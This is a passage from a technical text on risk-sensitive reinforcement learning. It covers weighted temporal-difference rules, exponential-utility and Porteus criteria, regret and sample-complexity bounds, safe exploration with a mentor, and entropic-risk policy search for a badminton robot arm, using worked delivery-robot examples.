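Neuneier and Mihatsch state that for every κ strictly between −1 and 1, exactly one table of values balances the weighted errors in all states. With a finite table and γ below 1, their algorithm converges to it with probability one under the usual conditions for Q-learning. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, and the learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

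The result rests on a contraction. Take any two tables and update every entry of both, using the average weighted error under the true probabilities. The largest difference between the tables then shrinks by at least the factor

1 − α(1 − |κ|)(1 − γ)

Repeated updates therefore move all tables towards the same one. As |κ| approaches 1, so does the factor, and learning slows. At κ = 0.9, the guaranteed progress per round is a tenth of that at κ = 0, although a larger α can make up for some of the slowdown.

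Neuneier and Mihatsch also bound the performance of the learned policy. Its average return approaches the best possible average as κ goes to 0, and its worst-case return approaches the best possible worst case as κ goes to 1. The second limit depends on how probable the worst transitions are. Weighing an accident of probability p as heavily as all other outcomes together requires κ = 1 − 2p. This is 0.9 for the collisions on route B and 0.998 for an accident that happens once in 1,000 trips. At 0.998, the guaranteed progress per round is only 1/500 of the risk-neutral figure. Rare accidents therefore require the slowest version of the algorithm, and a robot also has the fewest chances to learn about them.

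### An investor in an artificial market

Neuneier and Mihatsch tested their rule on an invented stock whose price moved between 1 and 2. The price tended to rise, but the higher it was, the more likely it was to crash. At each step, the investor chose between holding the stock and holding cash. Cash earned nothing, and moving from cash into stock incurred a fixed transaction cost plus one proportional to the sum invested.

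Mihatsch and Neuneier generated 2,000 prices for training. On each trial, the program picked one of these prices and a current investment at random and updated its table. As κ rose, the investor bought in fewer situations. At κ = 0.3 the policy changed only for an investor holding cash, who would have to pay the transaction cost to buy. At κ = 0.8 it also became more cautious for an investor already holding stock. At κ = 0.9 the investor chose stock in only five situations, and at κ = 1, which reproduces Heger's criterion, the investor never chose stock.

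Mihatsch and Neuneier then ran 10,000 simulations for each of κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4, starting from a state in which a crash was very likely. The risk-averse policies had fewer losses, and the distribution of gains was not significantly different.

The training cost the investor nothing, however. Neuneier and Mihatsch assumed that the investor's trades do not move the price, so a program can replay past prices and calculate what any decision would have earned. A robot's actions do change what happens next, so a recording cannot show where the robot would have gone if it had steered differently.

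### Why discounting is awkward

In 1998 Neuneier and Mihatsch objected to learning exponential utility directly because the best policy may change over time even in an unchanging discounted problem, and because no corresponding algorithm could work without a model. By 2002 they had softened the second objection, writing that there was no obvious way to design such a model-free algorithm.

Both problems come from the discount factor. Let R₁ be the discounted return from the next step onwards. Then

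exp(β(r₀ + γR₁)) = exp(βr₀) × exp(βγR₁)

An agent with risk parameter β therefore needs to know how an agent with parameter βγ would value the next state. That value depends in turn on an agent with parameter βγ², and so on, so each parameter needs its own table. Q-learning needs the same table on both sides of its equation, but here no table is defined in terms of itself. The shrinking parameter also explains why the delivery robot switches to the risky route after 168 trips.

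Evan Porteus had studied a way out in 1975. At every step the agent takes the certainty equivalent with the same β and only then applies the next discount:

Q(s, a) = (1/β) log E[exp(β(r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)))]

Now the same table appears on both sides of the equation, and one policy is best at all times. With β = −0.02, the delivery robot takes the safe route on every trip. The κ rule applies the same weights at every step, so its policy does not change over time either.

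Porteus's criterion differs from the exponential utility of the discounted return, though. Suppose a fair coin toss pays +1 or −1 two steps from now, with β = −1 and γ = 0.9. The discounted return is +0.81 or −0.81, and its certainty equivalent is −0.297. Porteus's step-by-step calculation first values the toss one step before the payment, at −0.360, and then multiplies by 0.9 to get −0.324. The agent is therefore more averse to distant risks than if it applied the exponential utility to the discounted return.

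### Learning exponential utility after all

Without discounting, a model-free algorithm is easier to find. In Howard and Matheson's recursion, the average of exp(βR) in one state is an average of exp(βr) times the value in the next state. The recursion contains no logarithm, so a single transition gives an unbiased sample. In the same year as Mihatsch and Neuneier's journal paper, Borkar (2002), in *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control*, proposed a counterpart of Q-learning for the undiscounted long-run criterion in finite Markov chains and proved that it converges with probability one. Mihatsch and Neuneier's objection therefore held, at most, for discounted problems.

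A rule for those problems followed about ten years later. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, passed the temporal-difference error through a general increasing function u. The κ rule is the special case in which u consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. Another choice is

u(δ) = (exp(βδ) − 1)/β

whose average is zero when E[exp(βδ)] = 1. Writing out δ and taking logarithms turns this condition into Porteus's equation. The agent can therefore learn his criterion from single transitions, without computing a logarithm.

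This function is problematic because it's very steep for large disappointments. Suppose the entry for route B has reached 12 after a run of safe trips, with α = 0.1 and β = −0.1. A collision produces an error of −32, which the function turns into −235, and the entry falls to −11.5. Under the κ rule with κ = 0.5, it would fall to 7.2. Shen and colleagues' convergence theorem requires the slope of u to stay between two positive limits, which an exponential doesn't do, so they cut the function off at large errors. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theorem to exponential utility by changing its assumptions.

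Shen and colleagues were mainly interested in people and asked 30 volunteers to play 80 rounds of an investment game. Their method described the volunteers' choices much better than ordinary Q-learning did. Most volunteers were risk-averse about results better than they had predicted and risk-seeking about worse ones, a mixture that no single value of β can express.

In May 2026, Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues presented two more algorithms for Porteus's equation in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*. They describe these as the first Q-learning-style algorithms for exponential utility in discounted problems, but they don't cite Shen and colleagues, whose exponential case has the same solution. Researchers had also optimised exponential criteria with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly.

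The first algorithm keeps two tables. One, g, changes quickly and tracks the average of exp(β(r + γ max Q)) for each state and action. The other holds the Q values and moves slowly towards (1/β) log g. Since Q barely changes while g settles, the agent takes the logarithm of an average that has nearly converged.

The second algorithm needs only one table, x, in which the values stay in exponential form. For negative β a smaller x is better, and the update is

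x(s, a) ← x(s, a) + α(exp(βr)[min over a′ of x(s′, a′)]^γ − x(s, a))

The agent recovers the Q values at the end as (1/β) log x.

Thoppe and colleagues prove that both algorithms converge with probability one, under conditions on how the agent samples states and actions. For the two-table version, they also show that the expected error after n updates can shrink at a rate close to 1/√n. That result assumes that states and actions are drawn independently at random, which is possible in a simulator but not on a moving robot. For the one-table version, they prove a rate only for a simplified problem with one unknown number.

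They illustrate the criterion with a choice between two actions. The safe action gives no immediate reward, while the risky one gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a trap, where the reward is −10 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent prefers the risky action, which has a value of 0.917, over the safe one, at 0.826. With β at about −0.11, the risky action has a value of −47.6 and the safe one 0.

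One of their theorems wrongly equates the solution of Porteus's equation with the exponential utility of the discounted return. The coin toss above is a counterexample, since the two criteria value it at −0.324 and −0.297. The convergence proofs don't depend on this claim, but the algorithms find the best policy under Porteus's step-by-step criterion, which may differ from the best policy under the exponential utility of the discounted return.

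Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, took a simpler approach that stays closer to the κ rule. They multiply each error by

2/(1 + exp(−βδ))

For negative β, this weight rises smoothly from near 0 for large positive errors to near 2 for large negative ones. If the results follow a normal distribution, the estimate settles exactly at the exponential certainty equivalent, which is the mean plus β/2 times the variance. The proof shows that when the estimate is at this value, the weighted contributions of positive and negative errors of equal size cancel. The proof covers only the average update, and Delétang and colleagues leave convergence from individual samples as a conjecture.

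When they gave the rule uniformly distributed numbers instead, the estimates missed the true values. Outcomes that include a rare collision are much further from a normal distribution than uniform numbers are. For route B at β = −0.1, the rule settles at 8.57, about twice the exact value of 4.22. Because the weight can't exceed 2, a disaster can't count for much more than it does in an ordinary average unless the weights on good results become very small.

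### Before the first accident

Like a robot that plans from its own trip records, an agent using any of these rules has no warning of an accident it has not yet had. Until the first collision on route B, a positive κ only slows the estimate's rise towards 12.

After a collision, the rule does help. Suppose the estimate has reached 12 and α is 0.1. One collision lowers it to 8.8 for a risk-neutral robot and to 7.2 for a robot with κ = 0.5, so both now prefer route A. Each will still try route B occasionally to explore. If those trips go well, the risk-neutral robot prefers route B again after five of them, and the risk-averse robot after 18. The chance of a second collision is 23% within five trips and 60% within 18, so the risk-averse robot will often have another collision, which lowers its estimate again, before it goes back to preferring route B.

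Heger's rule is stricter, since a single collision makes the robot avoid an action permanently. But the rule updates each entry in the table separately. If a building has 1,000 states and the robot has five actions, the table has 5,000 entries, and a collision at one corner doesn't lower the entry for an identical corner down the corridor.

The convergence theorems make early safety even harder, because they require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, including those that end in collisions. Shen and colleagues point out that the agent cannot be too greedy until it has explored thoroughly. Learning also slows down as κ approaches 1, which is a practical reason to postpone caution. Later work credits Mihatsch and Neuneier with the advice to keep κ small until the values have settled and then raise it in further runs. A physical robot trained this way would be least cautious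 early on, when it knows least about its surroundings.

Delétang and colleagues did count a kind of accident, stepping into water, in a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a reward while staying dry. On half of all steps, a wind pushed the agent one square in a random direction. They trained agents for 500,000 iterations at five values of β from −0.8 to 0.8, then ran each finished policy 1,000 times. Agents with lower β spent less time in the water. The most risk-averse agent took the longest route and sometimes failed to reach the goal. These counts all come from finished policies, so they don't show whether the cautious agents also spent less time in the water while learning.

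## Fei and colleagues, 2020: how much exploration a risk-averse learner needs

Convergence theorems establish where an agent's estimates end up, but not how many trials it takes to get there. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied this question for exponential utility in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: Near-Optimal Risk-Sample Tradeoff in Regret*, which they believe is the first analysis of its kind. They found that a more risk-averse agent needs more exploration, and the amount can grow exponentially.

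In their setting, the agent learns over K episodes of H steps each. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, there are S states and A actions, and the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. It chooses a policy before each episode and learns from what happens. The *regret* is its total shortfall against the best policy:

Regret(K) = Σₖ [V*(sₖ) − Vₖ(sₖ)]

Here sₖ is the state where episode k starts, V*(sₖ) is the highest certainty equivalent any policy can achieve from that state, and Vₖ(sₖ) is the certainty equivalent of the policy the agent used.

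Regret depends on the policy, so with β = −0.1 the delivery robot incurs a regret of 10 − 4.22 = 5.78 each time it chooses route B, whether or not it collides. If it never learns, its total regret grows in proportion to the number of trips. Under the algorithms of Fei and colleagues, total regret grows only with √K, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

### Optimism in a cautious learner

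The first algorithm, *risk-sensitive value iteration*, starts by giving every action at step h the value H − h + 1, the most that the agent could still earn. In each episode it then does the following, here for negative β:

1. Working backwards from the last step, it takes every action tried so far and averages exp(β(r + V(s′))) over the recorded trials, where s′ is the state that followed and V(s′) is the current estimate of its value. Call this average w.
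2. It subtracts a bonus b = c(1 − exp(βH))√(S log(2SAT/δ)/N). N is the number of times the agent has tried the action, T = KH is the total number of steps, δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and c is a constant.
3. It converts the result back into a value, Q = (1/β) log(w − b), and limits it to H − h + 1.
4. It runs the episode, always choosing the action with the highest Q, and adds the results to its records.

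When β is negative, a smaller w means a higher value, so subtracting a bonus from w makes rarely tried actions look better.

The second algorithm, *risk-sensitive Q-learning*, keeps no records of past transitions. After the t-th trial of an action, it computes

w = (1 − α)exp(βQ) + α exp(β(r + V(s′)))

with α = (H + 1)/(H + t). It subtracts α times a similar bonus and converts the result back into Q. This saves memory and computing time.

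In both algorithms, β determines how the agent weighs the results it has seen, while the bonus compensates for its lack of data. The agent is therefore cautious about random outcomes but still optimistic about actions it has little data on. The bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so caution eventually outweighs this optimism, but this may take a long time.

Suppose the delivery robot has β = −0.1, already knows that route A returns 10, and is learning about route B. Rescaling the returns so that −20 becomes 0 and 12 becomes 1 changes β to −3.2. Suppose also that the constant and the logarithm together contribute a factor of 1 to the bonus, which is probably too low. After 20 trips with one collision, w is 0.089 and the bonus is 0.214. Subtracting the bonus from w gives a negative number, so the limit in step 3 applies, and the robot still values route B at 12, the return from a trip without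 a collision. It needs about 600 trips, with about 30 collisions, before it settles on route A. Under Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule, a single collision made the robot prefer route A, at least for a while.

The optimism keeps the agent from abandoning a good action after one unlucky outcome, but it provides no protection during learning. Measured in units of return, the bonus is proportional to (exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β|, so it grows with risk aversion. Making β more negative in the hope of a more careful robot therefore makes the robot explore more.

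### Why the data can grow exponentially

Fei and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and logarithms, the regret of their two algorithms is at most

λ(|β|H²)√(H³S²AT) for value iteration

λ(|β|H²)√(H⁴SAT) for Q-learning

where λ(u) = (exp(3u) − 1)/u. As β approaches 0, λ approaches 3, which gives the known bounds for risk-neutral learning. They also prove a lower bound. For large K and H, every algorithm has, on some problem, an expected regret of at least a constant times

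((exp(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β|)√(T log T)

Fei and colleagues are generous in calling their algorithms near-optimal. For ten steps and |β| = 0.1, the factor λ in the upper bounds is about 10¹², while the corresponding factor in the lower bound is 6.5. Both factors grow exponentially, but with very different exponents.

The exponential factor is not an artifact of units, because the certainty equivalent of an episode always lies between 0 and H. Even an agent that learns nothing therefore has a regret of at most KH over K episodes, and a bound with an enormous factor is no better than this until K is enormous too. If the regret is C√K, the average shortfall per episode falls below ε only after about C²/ε² episodes, so a factor of exp(|β|H/2) in the regret multiplies the number of episodes by exp(|β|H).

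This is because the criterion gives great weight to rare failures. With ten steps and β = −1, a perfect run has a return of 10 and contributes exp(−10), or 0.000045, to the average of exp(βR). A run that fails immediately has a return of 0 and contributes 1, as much as 22,026 perfect runs. If a policy fails immediately once in 22,026 episodes and is otherwise perfect, its mean return is 9.9995 but its certainty equivalent is only 9.31. To distinguish it from a policy that never fails, the agent has to run tens of thousands of episodes, because a shorter trial will probably contain no failures.

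Essakine and Vernade (2026) use problems of this kind to prove their own lower bound in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*. For negative β, the probability of failure is about exp(−|β|H), and the agent has to find the one combination of time, state and action, among roughly SAH candidates, that makes it slightly smaller. As the horizon grows, the required number of episodes rises about as fast as failures become rarer. The agent still has to experience failures to find the right combination, but the number it must go through doesn't grow exponentially.

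At β = −0.1, the adversary who changes the odds raises the collision probability on route B to 56%, but the robot collects its data in a world where the probability is 5%. Essakine and Vernade show that the gap between these two sets of odds governs how fast the agent can learn. They measure this gap by the variance of exp(βR) divided by the square of its mean, which is 5.55 for route B. The robot needs about 555 trips to estimate the certainty equivalent with a standard error of 1, compared with 49 for the ordinary mean. With returns between −20 and 12, no route could have a ratio above 5.64 at this β, so a rare, serious collision is close to the hardest case for such a learner.

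### The bounds in 2026

A 2021 follow-up by Fei and co-workers had already removed the square from the exponent, leaving a regret factor of about exp(|β|H). Essakine and Vernade reduce this factor to exp(|β|H/2)/|β| and prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithms and terms that matter less as K grows.

Their main subject is *best-policy identification*, in which the agent explores until it can identify a policy within ε of the best, with error probability at most δ. Like the algorithms of Fei and colleagues, their algorithm adds a bonus to rarely tried actions, but it adjusts the bonus to the variance in the data. After each episode, it computes an upper limit on how far its current policy could be from the best one, and it stops once that limit is small enough. The number of episodes it needs grows with exp(|β|G), where G is the largest total reward possible in an episode. For small ε,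 this matches their lower bound up to constants and logarithms. Converting the earlier regret bounds would have given exp(2|β|H).

The difference between the two exponents is large. In the table, x is |β|G, and G is assumed to be about as large as H. The last column compares Essakine and Vernade's bound with its risk-neutral limit, again omitting constants and logarithms.

| x | exp(x) | exp(2x) | Episodes needed, as a multiple of the risk-neutral number |
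|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 148 | 22,026 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 485 million | 220 |
| 20 | 485 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 million |

The last column is smaller than exp(x) because the bound also has x² in its denominator. Mild risk aversion therefore requires almost no extra exploration, and the exponential makes the amount required impractical only when x is well above 5.

Using G instead of H helps when rewards are sparse. If a robot earns a single reward of 1 for arriving, G is 1 however long the trip takes. Heavy penalties increase G because they widen the range of possible returns. The delivery robot's returns span 32 points, so at β = −0.1, x is 3.2 and exp(x) is about 25. If a collision costs 200 points instead of 20, x becomes 21.2 and exp(x) about 1.6 billion. These are worst-case figures, and a particular robot may learn much faster. But the more heavily a designer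 penalises serious accidents, the closer the guarantees come to being useless.

Essakine and Vernade also compared their algorithm with earlier ones on a simulated problem with eight states. It had lower regret at every β they tried, and its advantage grew with risk sensitivity.

### Learning from a simulator

In *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, Mortensen and Talebi (2025) studied discounted problems without a final step, in which 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon. As in Porteus's criterion, the agent takes a certainty equivalent at every step, but it discounts the certainty equivalent instead of discounting the next value first. They showed that every algorithm needs a number of samples that grows with exp(|β|/(1 − γ)) in the worst case, while the number their own algorithm needed grows with exp(2|β|/(1 − γ)). Essakine and Vernade set out to close this gap.

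Their algorithm assumes a *generative model*, a simulator that can be queried at any state. It draws the same number of samples for every action in every state, estimates the transition probabilities from them, and then computes a policy. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same algorithm more carefully and reduced the exponent in its upper bound to match the lower bound. The two bounds still differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² for learning the values, and by a larger factor for learning a policy. With the Open Ant's discount factor of 0.998, the horizon is 500 steps and the bounds for learning the values differ by a factor of 250,000, so the number of samples needed in practice is far from settled.

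In May 2026, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, extended the analysis to a larger family of criteria, again with a simulator. An optimized certainty equivalent has the form

max over η of {η + E[u(X − η)]}

One can think of η as the part of an uncertain outcome X that the agent counts on in advance, and u as the utility of the rest. Different choices of u give exponential utility with negative β, a mean-variance criterion, or CVaR.

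They prove that an agent can learn such a criterion from a finite number of samples only if u is finite everywhere. If u assigns minus infinity to some shortfalls, no number of samples is enough for all problems. Heger's worst-case criterion is an example, since it sets u to minus infinity for any shortfall. An accident of tiny probability changes the worst case completely, and no finite record of safe trips can rule it out. CVaR, by contrast, can be learned, and the number of samples it needs grows polynomially. Going from the worst 10% of outcomes to the worst 1% multiplies that number by about 100.

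All three discounted results depend on the simulator. In the work of Fei and colleagues, and in that of Essakine and Vernade, the agent instead learns from episodes that it plays out from a starting state. A crash in a simulator uses one query, but a real car can't sample the result of turning the wheel sharply on ice at full speed unless someone first puts it in that situation.

### When learning cannot resume

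Fei and colleagues name autonomous driving as an application in which managing risk is critical, and Mortensen and Talebi mention transportation. But in an episodic model, a crash can reduce the total reward by at most H, the most an episode can give, and the next episode starts with an undamaged car. In the experiments on real machines, people did the resetting. Kendall's safety driver steered the car back into its lane, and someone picked Minitaur up from the floor.

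Work on problems without episodes commonly assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret fall into traps if there are any. Cohen and colleagues considered a weaker goal, which they call *strong asymptotic optimality*. It requires that, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its present position, with probability one. An agent that has wrecked itself can meet this standard, because it can no longer achieve anything better.

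Their theorem also requires the *No Heaven Assumption*, which states that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability one, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent has no recurring, recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than negligible probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

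The proof uses an environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent has, for example, driven off a certain cliff ten times, and then gives maximal rewards forever. An agent that stops after nine attempts cannot distinguish this environment from the real one. Since it is guaranteed to do well in both, it has to make the tenth attempt, and by the same reasoning the eleventh. It therefore tries every computable course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, the agent survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero. At ε = 1%, this bound falls below 1% after 459 attempts.

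Risk aversion doesn't seem to avoid this problem. A guaranteed maximal reward has the maximal certainty equivalent for every β, so the same argument should apply to an agent that is guaranteed to approach the best certainty equivalent in every computable environment.

The theorem is less damning for robots than it sounds. It requires the agent to treat every computable environment as possible, including the one that rewards the tenth plunge, and an engineer can rule such environments out. Fei's algorithms have narrower guarantees, because they assume finitely many states and a fresh start for each episode. The theorem also doesn't specify when the destruction occurs, which could be long after a car has been scrapped. And a car with a barrier that makes a fatal crash impossible counts as incapacitated in this technical sense, although its owner would probably want the barrier.

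Cohen and colleagues conclude that the usual performance goals are unsuitable for dangerous environments, and that safe-exploration researchers need to decide what they are trying to achieve. They think an agent can reasonably stop exploring once it estimates that the risk of another trial outweighs the benefit, even though it may then miss the best policy.

They also propose a more modest goal. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough from exploration, it may hand control to a mentor, such as a human pilot, and watch what the mentor does. In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes, it did better than both a weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

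This arrangement makes exploration only as safe as the mentor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to let the agent act and have a person block dangerous actions, if the person can recognise them in time. They doubt that a person always can. In a complicated environment, people may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because those sequences are unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when a machine begins one.

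## A robot arm learning badminton

The algorithms of Mihatsch and Neuneier and of Fei and colleagues keep a separate entry for every state and action. This doesn't work for a robot arm, because its joint angles and speeds vary continuously and it can only ever visit a tiny fraction of the combinations. Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, applied exponential utility to an arm with a badminton racket so that it would learn strokes of varying riskiness, from a defensive backhand to an aggressive smash. They did not achieve this, but a one-variable problem in the paper shows how risk aversion affects exploration.

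### Exploring with whole movements

The robot learns by *policy search*. An engineer fixes the general form of the movement but leaves a list of numbers θ open, such as the position and speed of each joint when the racket meets the shuttlecock. The robot then searches for good values of θ. For each attempt, it draws θ from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, carries out the movement and records the return R(θ). After a batch of attempts, it adjusts μ and σ.

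Here σ sets the amount of exploration. Kendall's car added noise to its controls at every step, whereas the arm makes one random draw per stroke. This keeps the stroke smooth, but a bad draw affects the whole stroke.

The robot tries to raise the certainty equivalent of the return over all these draws:

C = (1/β) log E[exp(βR(θ))]

To do so, it needs the gradient of C, which shows how C responds to small changes in μ and σ. Such changes affect how often the robot draws each θ, but not what the movement then earns. If π(θ) is the probability density of the draws, the gradient of any average E[f(θ)] is therefore E[f(θ)∇log π(θ)], which the robot can estimate from its own attempts. Applying this rule to C gives

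∇C = E[∇log π(θ) × (1/β)exp(β(R(θ) − C))]

The average of ∇log π(θ) is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. Subtracting the constant 1/β from the second factor therefore changes nothing on average:

∇C = E[∇log π(θ) × (exp(β(R(θ) − C)) − 1)/β]

Shen and colleagues applied the same function to temporal-difference errors, whereas here its input is the difference between the return of a whole movement and the certainty equivalent.

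The second factor is the attempt's weight. A positive weight moves μ towards the attempt's θ, and a negative weight moves it away. The weights also change σ, which grows if draws more than one standard deviation from μ did well and shrinks if they did badly.

Suppose four strokes miss the target by 0, 1, 1 and 6 metres, and each stroke's return is minus that distance. If the robot estimates C from these four strokes, it gives them the following weights.

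| Miss (metres) | β = −0.5 | β near 0 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | −4.6 | −4.0 | −1.8 |

The risk-averse robot treats the first three strokes almost alike and mainly learns to avoid the bad one. The risk-seeking robot gives the perfect stroke about ten times the weight of the two near misses.

As β approaches 0, the weight becomes R − E[R], the return minus its average. This gives the ordinary risk-neutral gradient with a *baseline*, a constant subtracted from the returns to reduce noise in estimates from a limited number of attempts. Nass and colleagues conclude that the risk-sensitive gradient automatically has this advantage, but that is only true once the constant 1/β is removed. In the first version of the formula, β = −0.01 adds about −100 to every weight, which cancels out over infinitely many attempts but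 adds a lot of noise to an estimate from 35 attempts.

### Why a cautious robot explores less

Nass and colleagues examined what happens to σ using a single parameter θ with the reward −|θ|, which is highest at θ = 0. They computed the gradient for many combinations of μ and σ. A risk-averse update always reduced σ, while a risk-seeking one sometimes increased it.

The reason is easiest to see when μ is positive and so far from 0 that almost every draw is positive too. The certainty equivalent is then very nearly

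C = −μ + βσ²/2

For a risk-neutral robot, the second term is zero, so the amount of exploration doesn't affect the objective. With β = −1, reducing σ from 2 to 1 raises C by 1.5, as much as moving the mean 1.5 units closer to the best setting. The robot therefore improves its score by exploring less, even though it is still far from the best setting and needs to explore to find it. With β = 1, the same reduction lowers C by 1.5, so the robot widens its search. Nass and colleagues found that a risk-seeking update can point away from the optimum when it gives uncertainty more weight than the expected return.

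They warn that risk aversion may make learning stop too early. If a robot finds a mediocre stroke and similar strokes are worse, it may narrow its search before trying a quite different one that works much better.

A risk-averse update always narrows the search if the reward is concave, meaning that its graph never curves upwards, because spreading out the draws then lowers the risk-averse certainty equivalent. If μ lies at the bottom of a dip, even a risk-averse update widens the search. With the reward θ² and a mean of 0, for example, every other setting is better than the present one. But a robot that has already learned something useful is more likely to be near a peak than in a dip.

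This result is consistent with Fei and colleagues' finding that a more risk-averse agent needs more exploration. A bonus made their agents explore, but policy search has no such bonus. Without it, risk aversion reduces exploration even though the robot needs more data to learn a cautious policy.

The smaller σ gives a physical robot some protection during learning, since small variations on a familiar movement cause fewer surprises than large ones. But the protection is crude, because the robot explores less wherever the return varies, whether the variation comes from a collision or a harmless miss. The robot also starts with whatever σ the engineer chose, so its first batch of attempts is equally varied for every β.

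Nass and colleagues also found that *relative entropy policy search* (REPS), a common method in robot learning, is risk-seeking by construction. REPS limits how far the distribution of θ can move in each update, as measured by relative entropy. It weights each attempt in proportion to exp(R/η), where η is a positive number that the algorithm computes from the limit and the returns. For small updates, this is the same as following the gradient of C with β = 1/η, which is always positive. An engineer who follows the gradient directly can choose a negative β, but has to set it by hand.

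Researchers who train language models have recently chosen the risk-seeking sign, because a wrong answer wastes only computing time and training often settles too early on a few familiar solutions. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, first tested this on a choice among 100 options, starting the learner near one worth 0.6. The learner stayed there when β was below 4 and found the best option, worth 1.0, when β was 4 or more. On mathematics problems, their method raised the share solved in at least one of 32 attempts by about four percentage points over standard training. However, *CURIO* (2026) notes that a larger β may reduce exploration of directions that look poor at first but are promising.

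### From a simplified shuttlecock to the arm

Before using the arm, Nass and colleagues simulated a shuttlecock flying along a parabola in two dimensions. The robot chose the velocity of the hit, which was disturbed by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. The penalty was the distance between the landing point and the target. They tried values of β between −1,000 and 1,000, with 1,000 samples per trial and ten separate runs using different random numbers.

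As risk aversion increased, the landing points varied less, but the policies hit more gently and tended to undershoot the target. Risk-seeking policies hit harder and tended to overshoot. The most risk-averse and most risk-seeking policies both failed to reach the target. The spread of the cost showed no clear trend.

The equation for the parabola explains the undershooting. If the shuttlecock starts at ground level, it lands at a distance of 2vₓvᵧ/g, where vₓ and vᵧ are its horizontal and vertical speeds and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The same disturbance to the velocity therefore shifts the landing point further after a harder hit. With speeds in metres per second, the landing point's standard deviation is about 0.6 metres for a hit at speed 5 and 1.2 metres at speed 10. A very risk-averse robot hits too softly and regularly falls short, because a harder hit would occasionally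 miss by more.

The real system was a Barrett WAM arm with cameras that tracked the shuttlecock. Software predicted where and how fast the shuttlecock would arrive, and the policy turned this prediction into joint positions and speeds for the moment of contact. The reward depended on the distance between racket and shuttlecock, plus a term for reaching a target afterwards. Because of hardware limits, Nass and colleagues simplified the task. The robot only had to return the shuttlecock, which always flew along the same path and arrived at the same point.

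Nass and colleagues trained the policies in a simulation of the arm, using 35 strokes per iteration for 150 iterations, or 5,250 strokes per run. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds, which is few for comparing policies. Moderately risk-averse policies, with β = −1 or −2, ended with a higher average return than the risk-neutral one, although their learning curves looked noisier. The criterion was meant to reduce the variability of the return, but the variance differed so much between runs that they could not draw a firm conclusion about it. More risk-averse policies hit faster, the opposite of what the simplified model had predicted.

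Nass and colleagues acknowledge that they did not achieve their goal of training strokes with different degrees of risk. They then trained a risk-neutral controller for longer and let the shuttlecock arrive anywhere within an area of about one square metre. Training took 800 iterations of 100 simulated strokes each. At ten seconds a stroke, those 80,000 strokes would have taken the real arm more than nine days without a break. The best controller returned 95% of serves in simulation. They transferred it to the real arm, where it returned a shuttlecock, but they give no success rate there.

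They claim more than this in their conclusion, writing that experiments on the real robot showed that moderate risk aversion can help find better solutions. But they optimised the risk-averse policies in simulation, and the only controller they describe moving to the real arm was risk-neutral. The paper therefore provides no evidence that exponential utility made a physical robot safer during or after learning.

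### Noise from the robot and noise from the world

Nass and colleagues attribute part of the disappointing result to what they call the entanglement of exploration variance and the system's own variability. In the simplified shuttlecock model, if the robot draws the speed of its hit with a standard deviation of 0.8 and the system's noise adds a disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.6, the variances add to 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the actual speed has a standard deviation of 1. A robot that doesn't explore would produce exactly the same spread of returns in a system whose noise has a standard deviation of 1.

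The criterion penalises both sources of variance alike, although the variance from exploration will disappear once learning ends. In this example, exploration accounts for 64% of the variance. The robot can reduce the penalty by exploring less, without learning which strokes are least sensitive to disturbances. Neither source is epistemic uncertainty, which is a separate problem.

In principle, the robot could separate the two sources, because it can record which θ it drew. It could repeat each stroke several times, calculate a certainty equivalent from the repetitions, and take an ordinary average over the different strokes. But repeating each stroke ten times would increase the total from 5,250 strokes to 52,500. Nass and colleagues leave the separation to future work.

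### Keeping the exponential under control

Treating a stroke as a single attempt with one return is reasonable for badminton. But a walking robot makes hundreds of decisions in a run, and the corresponding gradient weights each of them by exp(βR), where R is the return for the entire run. One lucky or unlucky run can therefore dominate the estimate. The weight can also become too large or too small for the computer to represent. If the return is 200 and β = 1, the weight is about 10⁸⁷, while the largest number in the 32-bit format common in neural networks is about 3 × 10³⁸. With β = −1, the computer rounds the weight to zero.

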